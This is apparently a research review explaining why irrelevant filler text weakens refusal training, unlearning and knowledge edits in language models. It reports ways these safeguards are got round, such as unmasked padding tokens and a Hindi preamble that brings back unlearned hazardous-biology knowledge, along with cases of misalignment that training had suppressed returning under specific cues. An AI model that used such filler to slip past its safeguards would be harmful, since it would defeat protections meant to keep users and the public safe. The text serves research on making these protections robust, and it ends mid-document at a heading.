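# Why irrelevant context weakens safety fine-tuning and model edits

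## Narrow interventions, filler, and how their interaction is measured

A narrow intervention is a change to a trained language model meant to alter one behaviour or one body of knowledge and leave the rest alone. Developers make such changes when a model does something they do not want, such as helping with a dangerous request or naming a chief executive who left last year. Training a new model would cost too much, so they either fine-tune the existing one (train it further on a small set of examples) or directly rewrite some of its weights, the numbers set by training.

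Many of these changes work well on the prompts that developers test but less well when unrelated text, or filler, comes before the same prompts. Filler can be as meaningless as placeholder Latin. A trained behaviour has context invariance if it stays the same when irrelevant text is added, and many narrow interventions lack it. Researchers disagree about why, and the measurements that could answer the question are easy to get wrong.

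### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. It picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

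Tokens influence one another through attention. Within a layer, the model compares the current token's hidden state with those of the tokens before it and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then mixes information from those tokens into the current hidden state in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. Several editing methods change this network's parameters, on the theory that it stores facts.

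Because the weights add up to one, extra tokens can only gain attention at the expense of others, an effect known as attention dilution. But filler also does something more general: it changes the hidden state at the last token, where the model forms its answer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, use a result that puts this in exact form. Let $A$ be the vector that enters the feed-forward network when the model reads the request alone, and $A'$ the vector when a block of text comes first. For that token, the added text has the same effect on the network's input as replacing its first weight matrix $W$ with

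$$W\left(I + \frac{(A' - A)A^{T}}{\|A\|^{2}}\right).$$

Multiplying this by $A$ gives $WA'$, as it should. Dherin and colleagues apply the formula to safety instructions, but the algebra holds for any text. Any preceding text amounts to a small temporary weight edit, so a developer who has deliberately edited a model's weights has to account for this second edit in every new context.

### Three kinds of narrow intervention

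Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Trainers show it such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining. After training, a model that would have written hate mail about a public figure replies that it cannot help.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, define unlearning as updating a model's weights so that the model loses access to potentially harmful information. They add that a good method should preserve general abilities and leave nothing for an adversary to recover. RMU, a widely studied method, trains the model so that its hidden states on passages about a hazardous subject move towards a fixed random vector, while its hidden states on ordinary text stay close to their original values. If RMU works, the model does little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology but still answers questions about history.

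Knowledge editing replaces a fact. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes it as a selective update that adds specific new knowledge and preserves the rest. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Apple", and that an editor wants to complete it with "Amazon". (The new fact need not be true. Invented ones make better tests, because the model cannot have known them already.)

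Developers usually train and test all three on short, clean prompts. Park and colleagues note that earlier work typically scored an edit on the edited sentence alone, with no text before it. Unlearning studies commonly use question-and-answer pairs or multiple-choice questions, according to *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), and these are a few lines long. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) observe that previous safety evaluations used short prompts. Guardrails, the separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, are also "trained and evaluated almost exclusively on short text", according to Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) in *LongGuard*. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that most have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

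Testing with a short prompt is convenient, and it also keeps out everything else that might affect the score. But it does not show what the intervention does in the middle of a long conversation. Training on longer passages does not automatically help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* that a fact learned from a passage can become hard to recall once the passage's earlier sentences are missing.

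### What counts as filler

Studies use six main kinds of filler, and a seventh kind of added text that sits on the border.

- Padding tokens are blanks that software adds so that prompts processed together have equal length. A mask normally hides them from attention. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, disabled that protection on purpose, to imitate a common programming mistake, and placed up to 128 of these tokens before each prompt.
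- Random tokens, drawn from the model's vocabulary, produce text with neither grammar nor meaning. Hadeliya and colleagues added as many as 200,000 in their main experiments.
- Dummy Latin is the "lorem ipsum" that designers use to fill a page. It has the look of language and no content.
- Foreign-script text is in a different writing system from the request. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, put a Hindi passage in front of English questions.
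- Coherent unrelated prose reads normally but has nothing to do with the task. Hadeliya and colleagues took fiction from five genres. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put Shakespeare's plays in front of mathematics problems.
- Repeated question-and-answer examples fill the prompt with exchanges that are already complete. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, used hundreds of them to reach 128,000 tokens, in some runs repeating a single harmless exchange throughout. They also built sets with harmful answers, but those are hardly irrelevant to a harmful request, since they demonstrate the very behaviour it asks for. Only the harmless sets are filler in the strict sense.
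- Related distractors share a subject with the request without answering it. To test an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, Park and colleagues might first insert a sentence about FIBA, the basketball federation.

Length and position vary as well. Hadeliya and colleagues, for instance, tried the same kind of filler before the task and after it.

### The measures

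Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, usually as judged by a second model. Himelstein and colleagues ran 200 requests and had the classifier Llama Guard 3 label the replies. Kim and colleagues used 50 requests, with GPT-4o as judge, after removing any that at least one of three models had answered under a plain, harmless instruction. This filter sensibly removes ambiguous requests, but it also puts those three models' starting scores close to zero, so added text can hardly lower their scores under the same instruction.

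Refusal rate is the share of replies that a judge counts as refusals. A reply can be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate. For example, Llama 2 7B produced strings of digits and broken words when Himelstein and colleagues put 16 padding tokens in front of a harmless question. A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate even though it is useless for harmless requests, so Dherin and colleagues measure both attack success and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. When they deleted a one-sentence safety instruction from the prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, attack success rose from 13.8% to 26.5% and over-refusal fell from 19.6% to 11.6%.

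The usual measure for edits is edit success, which depends heavily on how success is defined. Park and colleagues let the model write up to 50 tokens and count a success only if the new answer appears and the old one does not. Earlier work often looked at the probabilities of the answers instead, which misses cases where the model gives the new answer and then returns to the old one a few words later.

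Unlearning studies mostly report accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, where blind guessing scores 25%. A model that scores 25% has lost the knowledge as far as the test can detect, but one that scores well below that has probably stopped answering. Doshi and Stickland counted every non-answer as wrong, and one of their unlearned Llama 3 models scored 3% on hazardous biology even though it got 59% of the questions it answered right. They had also selected only unlearned models that scored under 20%, which is below the level of guessing, and this favoured models that fail to answer.

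Jang and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the written reply and comparing the logits for A, B, C and D. An RMU model that scored 14% on its written answers scored 30% this way. The distinction matters for filler in particular, because text that only returns a model to the answer format will raise a raw score of 3% towards the 25% expected from guessing, without recovering any knowledge.

### Retained effect

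To find out how much of an intervention survives filler, one needs the model as it was before the change. Write $b$ for the unmodified model's score and $t$ for the changed model's score on the same measure, with "clean" for the prompt alone and "pad" for the prompt with filler:

$$\text{retained effect} = \frac{b_{\text{pad}} - t_{\text{pad}}}{b_{\text{clean}} - t_{\text{clean}}}$$

The numerator is the intervention's effect on prompts with filler, and the denominator is its effect on clean prompts. A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none of it did. The formula works whether the intervention raises or lowers the score, because the signs cancel.

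Take an invented case. A model refuses 40% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning raises that to 90%. With filler in front, the fine-tuned model refuses only 60%. Here are two ways in which that could come about:

| Refusal rate | Clean | With filler, case A | With filler, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned model | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Retained effect | – | 0.4 | 1.0 |

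Anyone who tests only the fine-tuned model sees the same fall from 90% to 60% in both cases and concludes that the fine-tuning has weakened. That is correct in case A, where the filler doesn't affect the unmodified model and the fine-tuning adds 20 points instead of 50. In case B, the filler also lowers the unmodified model's score by 30 points, perhaps because it makes both models worse at recognising a harmful request or writing a coherent reply. The fine-tuning still adds 50 points. More robust fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable response to case A but would miss the underlying problem in case B.

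Case B is plausible because filler impairs some models on tasks unrelated to safety. Rodionov and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6% on a set of hard science questions when a passage of Shakespeare preceded the questions, although Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6%.

Published results seldom include all four scores. Jang and colleagues report that an unmodified model scores 66.5% on hazardous biology questions. After unlearning with a method called ELM, it scores about 30%, or 57.3% when Hindi filler precedes the question. Their tables don't include the unmodified model's score with the same filler. If that score were still 66.5%, the retained effect would be about 0.25. If it were 60%, the retained effect would be about 0.07. Most of the unlearning is lost in both cases, but the estimates differ by a factor of about three because of the missing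 score.

Park and colleagues did test the unmodified model. They edited Llama 3 with MEMIT, a standard method, and then put sentences that mention the new answer in front of the test prompt. Edit success rose from 90.9% to 93.6%, which on its own suggests that the edit got stronger. But the unmodified model also gave the new answer far more often, 40.1% of the time instead of 1.3%, because the added sentences contained it. The retained effect is (40.1 − 93.6) / (1.3 − 90.9), or 0.60, which means the edit made about 40% less difference with the added sentences than without them.

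The retained effect of 0.60 is close to the maximum possible. Scores cannot exceed 100% and the unmodified model scored 40.1%, so the retained effect could not have exceeded 0.67. The ratio can also mislead if filler reduces both models to gibberish. Neither then refuses anything, so the retained effect is zero even though the fine-tuning was no more fragile than the rest of the model. The ratio is best read alongside the raw scores and a test on harmless tasks.

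Values above 1 are also possible, because preceding text sometimes helps. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B carried out tasks with software tools under a safety instruction. It behaved safely in 14.8% of tests at the start of a conversation and in 87.4% after a run of ordinary tasks.

### Four explanations

Four explanations compete to account for the cases in which filler does weaken an intervention:

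1. The intervention holds only within an input region, a set of inputs (or of the hidden states they produce) that resemble its training data, and filler moves the request outside it.
2. Filler takes attention away from the tokens that a safety mechanism depends on.
3. Long context impairs the whole model, and the trained behaviour declines along with everything else.
4. The old knowledge or behaviour is still in the weights, and text on a related subject brings it back.

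## The view that an intervention covers only inputs like its training data

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests trains it on examples of refusals, but those examples fit more than one rule. If every example is a short English question at the start of a conversation, the examples fit "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests that are short, in English and at the start of a conversation" equally well. According to the first explanation, training often produces something closer to the narrower rule. The intervention then works only on inputs like its training data, and filler weakens it by making the request less like that data. The filler doesn't change the weights, so the intervention works again once the filler is removed.

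### A gate with a threshold

A single artificial neuron is enough to show how this could happen. Suppose an intervention changes the model's output by an amount

$$\text{effect} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token, $w$ is a direction learned in training, and $w \cdot h$ measures how far the hidden state points in that direction. $b$ sets a threshold, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged.

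Let $b = -2$. A prompt like those in the training data gives $w \cdot h = 3$, so the effect is 1. Filler then lowers $w \cdot h$ to 1.5. The sum is now −0.5, and the effect is 0. (These numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a model.)

Because of the threshold, halving $w \cdot h$ removes the effect completely instead of only halving it. A real intervention probably involves many neurons with different thresholds, so its effect should fade as filler accumulates, perhaps steeply, rather than switch off at a single point.

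It makes sense that training produces thresholds, because a narrow intervention has to leave the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged. RMU's training objective, for example, rewards a large change to the hidden states on hazardous passages and no change on ordinary text. A page of ordinary prose followed by a hazardous question contains both kinds of text. If the training data has no such mixtures, the data doesn't determine which side of the threshold they fall on.

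The gate also allows filler to strengthen the intervention. Text that raised $w \cdot h$ from 3 to 4 would double the effect, which could account for the Llama model that behaved more safely after a run of ordinary tasks. But a view that fits both outcomes risks explaining nothing unless someone can measure closeness to the training data separately. Without that measurement, "outside the input region" just means "where the intervention failed". Finding that filler does damage therefore supports this view only weakly. Failures that depend on what the training data contained, or that someone could predict from the hidden states, would support it much better.

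### What one gradient step learns

Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect narrow regions. Their theorem concerns a simplified transformer that learns from a single sequence by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts each weight a little in whichever direction makes the training example more probable. The last token gives almost all its attention to two earlier tokens, $p$, which is relevant to the answer, and $q$, which is irrelevant. In a passage that gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and then his 2022 World Cup win, $p$ might be his name and $q$ part of the date.

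After one gradient step, the model gives the new answer the highest logit if both $p$ and $q$ are present, but if $q$ is missing, a token that the model already associated with $p$ gets a higher logit. This happens because the part of the model that makes the prediction receives only an attention-weighted mixture of $p$ and $q$, and the gradient step ties the new answer to that mixture.

A calculation much simpler than their proof shows the mechanism. It treats $p$ and $q$ as perpendicular unit vectors, so an equal mixture, rescaled to unit length, is $m = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$. It assumes that after the gradient step, the new answer scores $m \cdot x$ when the model reads a mixture $x$, while the old answer still scores $p \cdot x$.

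| What the model reads | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| $p$ alone | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $p$, $q$ and an unrelated token | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The new answer scores higher than the old one when the original context is present and lower when it is absent. Zhou and colleagues only removed context, so applying their theorem to added filler is an inference. That inference fails in this calculation because, as the last row shows, an unrelated token shrinks both scores in the same proportion and the new answer still scores higher.

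To reverse the result, the filler would have to do more, such as take attention from $q$ but not from $p$, bring its own associations with the old answer, or change the hidden states of $p$ and $q$, as happens in any model with several layers. But if the new answer depended on a gate with a fixed threshold of, say, 0.9, shrinking its score from 1.00 to 0.82 would be enough. All of these are plausible, but none follows from the theorem.

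The accompanying experiments also test missing context. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on whole passages that each contained several facts, then asked about each fact separately. Recall was worse for facts that came later in a passage, by up to 38.3% on a measure of similarity in meaning and up to 56.0% on a measure of shared wording. A later fact has more text before it during training, so a question without that text differs more from the training example.

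They then checked that the original preceding text didn't contain the answer and put it back in front of each question. The probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely, so the model had stored the facts and could recall them when that text was present. Some of the recovery may be ordinary help from context, since sentences about a footballer's career would make "World Cup" a more likely answer in an unedited model too. The edited model's scores alone don't show how much of the recovery came from this effect.

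Two obvious remedies failed. Training on one sentence at a time helped late facts slightly but hurt early ones, and recall still declined with position. This may be because a sentence about what "he" won is of little use without the sentence that names him. Training on several paraphrases of each passage made recall worse at every position, though it should have helped if the model had tied each fact to the exact words before it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have added noise, or that repeating the same meaning reinforced the model's reliance on context. They then built COIN, a training method that penalises this reliance directly.

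### Fixed patterns in the training data

In the theorem, the context token matters only because it was present during training. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found much the same effect in full-sized language models, using text unrelated to the trained behaviour.

Riché and Warncke were studying inoculation prompting, a technique used when training data teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use, hoping that the model has learned to show the unwanted trait only in response to the instruction. As a control, they replaced the instruction with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or a perfume designer persona.

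Riché and Warncke fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 examples to answer in French and in a playful tone. When the training prompts began with irrelevant text that was missing at test time, some of the traits weakened or disappeared. Both disappeared when the test prompt had no introductory text. The model had learned to answer playfully and in French after a particular irrelevant sentence. When they replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, most of the French came back, as one would expect if the fixed wording had become a condition for answering in French.

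The researchers write that any fixed pattern in the training data can have this effect, but their results better support the weaker claim that fixed patterns often do. Irrelevant prompts suppressed traits strongly in the French experiment and moderately in four others, and one experiment was inconclusive. In the seventh, which taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more widely to ordinary chat. Each data point comes from a single training run, so some of this variation could be chance.

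Filler may weaken ordinary safety training because that training is full of fixed patterns. Riché and Warncke note that even the markers around a system prompt can become a condition when the prompt's wording varies. In a typical refusal example, the harmful request comes immediately after the marker that opens the user's turn. Filler leaves the marker in place but puts a page of text between it and the request. If the model has learned to refuse harmful requests *in that position*, filler would break the condition without changing the request. This is a reasonable guess, and testing it would require only refusal data in which the request's position varies.

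Work on emergent misalignment provides evidence from safety training itself. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A common remedy is to add ordinary helpful conversations to the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this remedy in *Conditional misalignment*. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0% for the model trained on 90% insecure code and 22.3% for the one trained on 20%.

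Adding the good data afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code. The second round of training was a narrow intervention in the usual sense, and it covered conversational prompts better than prompts that looked like code.

In their cleanest experiment, fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe, so the subject was the only consistent difference between good and bad examples. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. The limits of the good behaviour closely matched the split in the training data. But these cues resemble the bad examples, so they are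 not irrelevant text. They show that the good behaviour is limited to a region of inputs, but not that adding irrelevant text moves a prompt outside that region.

It is also hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether the intervention covers it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model that was trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and seemed normal by default. The model still misbehaved to some degree under system prompts that mentioned writing code, including one about *secure* code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to an invented token that stood for quarantine. After fine-tuning, the token's presence mattered more than the meaning of the sentence containing it. A prompt that negated the quarantine often still produced the behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied a lot between training runs.

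*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they produced hidden states similar to those of the training prompt. Similarity between the texts was an incomplete predictor. Hidden-state similarity is the kind of independent measure the view needs, and it fits a gate that depends on $h$ rather than the text. The next step is to use it to predict which fillers will defeat a refusal or an unlearned model.

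Later training can also remove a safety behaviour from some of the inputs it used to cover. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared published versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. The earlier version refused harmful requests with or without an added formatting instruction. The later version still refused the requests on their own but often complied when a formatting instruction was added. For one request to spread false information about a business rival, compliance went from 0% to 95% when the user set a word limit.

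Xiao and Aranguri traced the change to the preference data. The examples most closely associated with it were harmful prompts, often with detailed demands about tone and format, in which the preferred reply complied. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 examples and retraining reduced harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those examples instead reduced them by 78%. This case differs from filler because a word limit bears on the answer, and the cause was bad examples rather than missing ones, but the failure still followed a pattern in the training data.

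### Hindi text and an unlearned model

The best-known result with genuine filler comes from Jang and colleagues, who tested eight unlearning methods (RMU, RMU with adversarial training, ELM, TAR, GradDiff, PB&J, RR and RepNoise) on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Besides adding filler, they translated the questions into other languages, turned them into poems and conversations, and removed technical terms.

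Hindi filler raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr 7B from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the unmodified model. No other rewording raised it nearly as much, and no other method showed a comparable recovery. The table gives accuracy from the logits, not the written answers.

| Model and method | No filler | English | Latin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% |
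| Mistral 7B, ELM | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 34.5% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.7% | 31.4% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.7% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, TAR | 27.8% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PB&J | 32.3% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RR | 32.4% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 32.3% |

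(A separate evaluation of the ELM version of Zephyr gave slightly higher figures: about 40% with English or Latin filler and 57.1% with Hindi.)

Hindi filler raised the scores of all four ELM models by 18 to 25 points, but the effect was specific to the method. Scores for RMU, PB&J and RR hardly changed, and these models kept general abilities close to those of the originals. TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU with adversarial training also resisted the filler, but they had lost more general ability, and Jang and colleagues suspect that this damage explains some of their apparent robustness.

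They trained probes on each layer to see where the knowledge went. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information, here the correct answer, from a model's hidden states. For RMU, the probes recovered nothing useful, with or without Hindi filler. For ELM, the probes did poorly on the plain questions but well when the Hindi passage was added.

That pattern fits a gate inside the model fairly well. If ELM had only stopped the model from stating answers it had already worked out, the probes should have found those answers in the plain condition. Jang and colleagues describe ELM as suppression at the output level, but their probe results suggest that it acts earlier. The ELM model's hidden states don't carry the answer in a form the probes can read when the question is plain, but they do when Hindi text precedes it. The original mechanism for recalling the answer must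 still be there, since a page of placeholder text can't have supplied the answer.

The results on translated questions are harder to fit into this view. If ELM covered only English prompts, translating a question should also take it outside that coverage. But the ELM version of Zephyr scored 29.6% in French, 29.0% in German and 29.3% in Hindi, about the same as in English. The Hindi score may not mean much, because a model of this size could do poorly on technical Hindi even before unlearning. The French and German scores are harder to dismiss, because Zephyr could probably answer a fair number of biology questions in both languages before unlearning.

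The suppression seems to cover a question's meaning in several languages, yet it fails when irrelevant Hindi text comes before an English question. A region defined by how the text looks can't explain this, but a region of hidden states could if a French question about a virus produces much the same state as the English one and a long Hindi preamble shifts that state a long way. The published probe results don't include a measurement of that shift, which would show whether this explanation is right.

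It is also unclear why English and Latin filler did less damage. Latin did more damage than English only in Zephyr. It did less in the other three ELM models, and none in the base version of Llama 3. Under the simplest version of the view, stranger text moves the hidden state further, so Latin should have done more damage than English in every model.

The three fillers also differ in more than language. The English text is ten whimsical sentences about cats, oak trees and campfires, and the Latin is ten sentences of lorem ipsum. The Hindi is four paragraphs explaining that they are placeholder text for designers. The Hindi text is longer than the other two, and tokenisers built mainly for English tend to split Hindi script into many small pieces, which makes the input even longer. The effect could therefore come from script, length or content. Length in tokens is probably not the whole explanation,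 because Llama 3's scores rose at least as much as Mistral's, even though Llama 3 has a much larger vocabulary and should need fewer tokens for the same Hindi. Jang and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may disrupt the learned suppression, and leave the question to future work.

The view's main gap here is that it doesn't explain why ELM should fail and RMU should not. Hindi text changes the hidden states in all of these models. ELM may cover a narrower region than RMU, but the only evidence for this so far is the difference in their results.

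### A news passage with no effect

Some interventions do hold when irrelevant text comes first. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with models that read both images and text. They taught the models about invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, then used a new method, FASD, to make the models forget 5% of those people. FASD lowers the probability of the specific words to be forgotten and separately trains the model to admit that it doesn't know.

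Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 61.67% of the multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people. FASD reduced this to 5.00%. Accuracy fell further, to 3.33%, when a fixed, irrelevant news passage preceded each question. The overlap between the model's open-ended answers and the correct wording also fell, from 0.080 to 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the passage had no effect on the original model, the retained effect on the multiple-choice questions would be 1.03.

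The change is tiny, since the two scores correspond to six and four correct answers out of 120 multiple-choice questions. The test also had only 50 open-ended questions and used one model, one unlearning method and one passage. Still, it shows that irrelevant text doesn't always bring forgotten knowledge back, which agrees with the flat rows for RMU and PB&J in the table above.

The result is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge is gone. The score of 5% is so low mostly because the model declined to answer, replying exactly "I don't know" to 70% of the plain questions. When Chen and colleagues forced it to pick a letter, without the news passage, it was right 15.83% of the time. The low score after the passage therefore shows mainly that the model kept declining to answer. A forced choice with the passage included would have been a better test of whether the knowledge remained.

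A few explanations could reconcile this with a limited input region. One news passage may be too mild a disturbance, as English filler nearly was for some of the ELM models. The photograph of the person stays in the prompt and may keep the hidden state close to its usual position. The test prompts also included a worked example before the question, so even the "plain" condition had some text in front. Finally, FASD trains the model on its own replies, which exposes it to more varied states than a fixed set of answers would. The published results don't favour any of these explanations over the others.

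### Padding tokens and what counts as foreign

Padding tokens look like the ideal filler for testing the view, because they have no meaning, no subject and no language. Himelstein and colleagues put increasing numbers of them, unmasked, in front of 200 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Padding tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 77.5% |

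With 128 tokens of padding, the model answered 155 of the 200 requests harmfully, compared with 16 with none. Harmful answers rose late and steeply as padding increased, roughly as one would expect if a set of gates closed one after another. The model can't have been writing gibberish, since a classifier would hardly label gibberish as harmful assistance. It could still write harmful answers and had largely stopped refusing to.

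Up to eight tokens, padding made the model safer, and the rate fell to 3.5%. The difference is only nine requests, but the rate fell steadily over four steps. A gate could produce this pattern if the first few tokens raised $w \cdot h$ and later ones lowered it, but the view gives no reason to expect that.

Himelstein and colleagues also checked whether padding makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart in a model's hidden states. They took 128 prompts of each kind and computed a silhouette score, which is high when two groups of points form tight, well-separated clusters. Across ten models, they found no clear relationship between the amount of padding and the score, although the score fell slightly in most of them. Harmful and harmless prompts therefore remained about as separable as before.

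This needn't count against the view, as the gate shows. Suppose harmful prompts have $w \cdot h = 3$ and harmless ones have $w \cdot h = 0$, and padding lowers both by 1.5. The two groups are still 3 apart, so a measure of their separation doesn't change. But the harmful prompts are at 1.5, below the threshold of 2, and the model no longer refuses them. A fixed threshold can fail when both groups move together, even if a classifier trained on the padded prompts could still tell them apart.

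It is unclear whether that happened in Llama 3.1 8B. Himelstein and colleagues measured how much padding changes a model's hidden states overall, and found the largest changes in Llama 2 7B and 13B and in two small Qwen models. Llama 3.1 8B changed less, yet its refusal rate fell sharply, so the total distance a hidden state moves is evidently a poor guide to whether the model still refuses. The direction could matter more, as it does in the gate, but the published curves don't show where padded prompts fall relative to a refusal threshold.

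The more serious difficulty is that the model has never had to read padding tokens, because they are masked in pretraining and every later stage. Unrelated English prose may be missing from the refusal examples, but it is common in pretraining. If refusal fails after such prose while other abilities hold up, the narrowness of the safety training is a plausible cause. A failure after 128 padding tokens could have many other causes.

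Padding also changed other behaviour. On a test of social stereotypes, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score for age in ambiguous questions fell from 47.6 without padding to 2.6 with 128 tokens. For physical appearance, it rose from 16.5 to 29.2 at 16 tokens, then dropped to 8.5. A score near zero could mean the model had become fairer, but random answers would also produce one. Some older and smaller models wrote noticeably worse text after as few as four padding tokens. The Gemma models' text quality held up throughout and sometimes improved.

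Padding therefore disturbs the model well beyond its safety training, so the attack success rate alone can't show how much of the collapse is specific to refusal. Running the same 200 requests with the same padding on a version of Llama 3.1 8B from before refusal training would provide the two scores needed to calculate the retained effect.

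## The view that filler dilutes what a safety mechanism reads

Filler could also weaken a safety mechanism trained on every kind of input. To refuse a request or label it unsafe, a model has to attend to the tokens that make the request harmful, and attention dilution leaves less attention for them. On this view, the mechanism still works but gets too little information from those tokens to respond.

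### The arithmetic of the softmax

Each layer of a model computes attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel computations, or heads, has its own weights. A head gives a score to every token it can read, then converts the scores into shares with the softmax function. A token with score $z_i$ receives

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some attention, however irrelevant it is.

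Suppose that 50 tokens state a harmful request and score 2 each, while every filler token scores 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, each request token gets about seven times as much attention as a filler token. With 200 filler tokens, the request as a whole receives

$$\frac{50 \times 7.39}{50 \times 7.39 + 200} \approx 65\%.$$

With 32,000 filler tokens, the request receives about 1.1% of the head's attention. The head still weights the request more heavily by the same factor of seven, but there is 160 times as much filler.

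To bring the share back to 65%, the request's scores would have to rise by $\ln 160 \approx 5.1$, from 2 to 7.1, because adding 5.1 to a score multiplies its exponential by 160. Each further doubling of the filler adds only about 0.7 to the required rise, because the rise is logarithmic. But the softmax doesn't raise the scores when the prompt gets longer, so the model must already have learned a large enough gap between the request's scores and the filler's.

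The size of the gap is also limited. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention scores in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed bounds, so every token's share of attention must approach zero as the input grows. When they gave two Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. The gap of 7.1 in the example is above both averages, though some heads had differences of more than 14.

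In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to find one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the faulty entry's share of attention fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. The added text was more of the same log, so its attention scores were probably nearly as high as the target's. Bansal and colleagues show that if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of a target token, the target's share is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$. For $\Delta = 2$ and 1,000 such tokens, that limit is 0.7%. Unrelated prose should draw less attention from a harmful request than log entries draw from one another.

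Other attention functions, such as α-entmax, avoid the problem. α-entmax gives low-scoring tokens exactly zero share of the attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that α-entmax can hold the share of high-scoring tokens constant at any context length if the score gap is large enough.

### Fifteen safety classifiers

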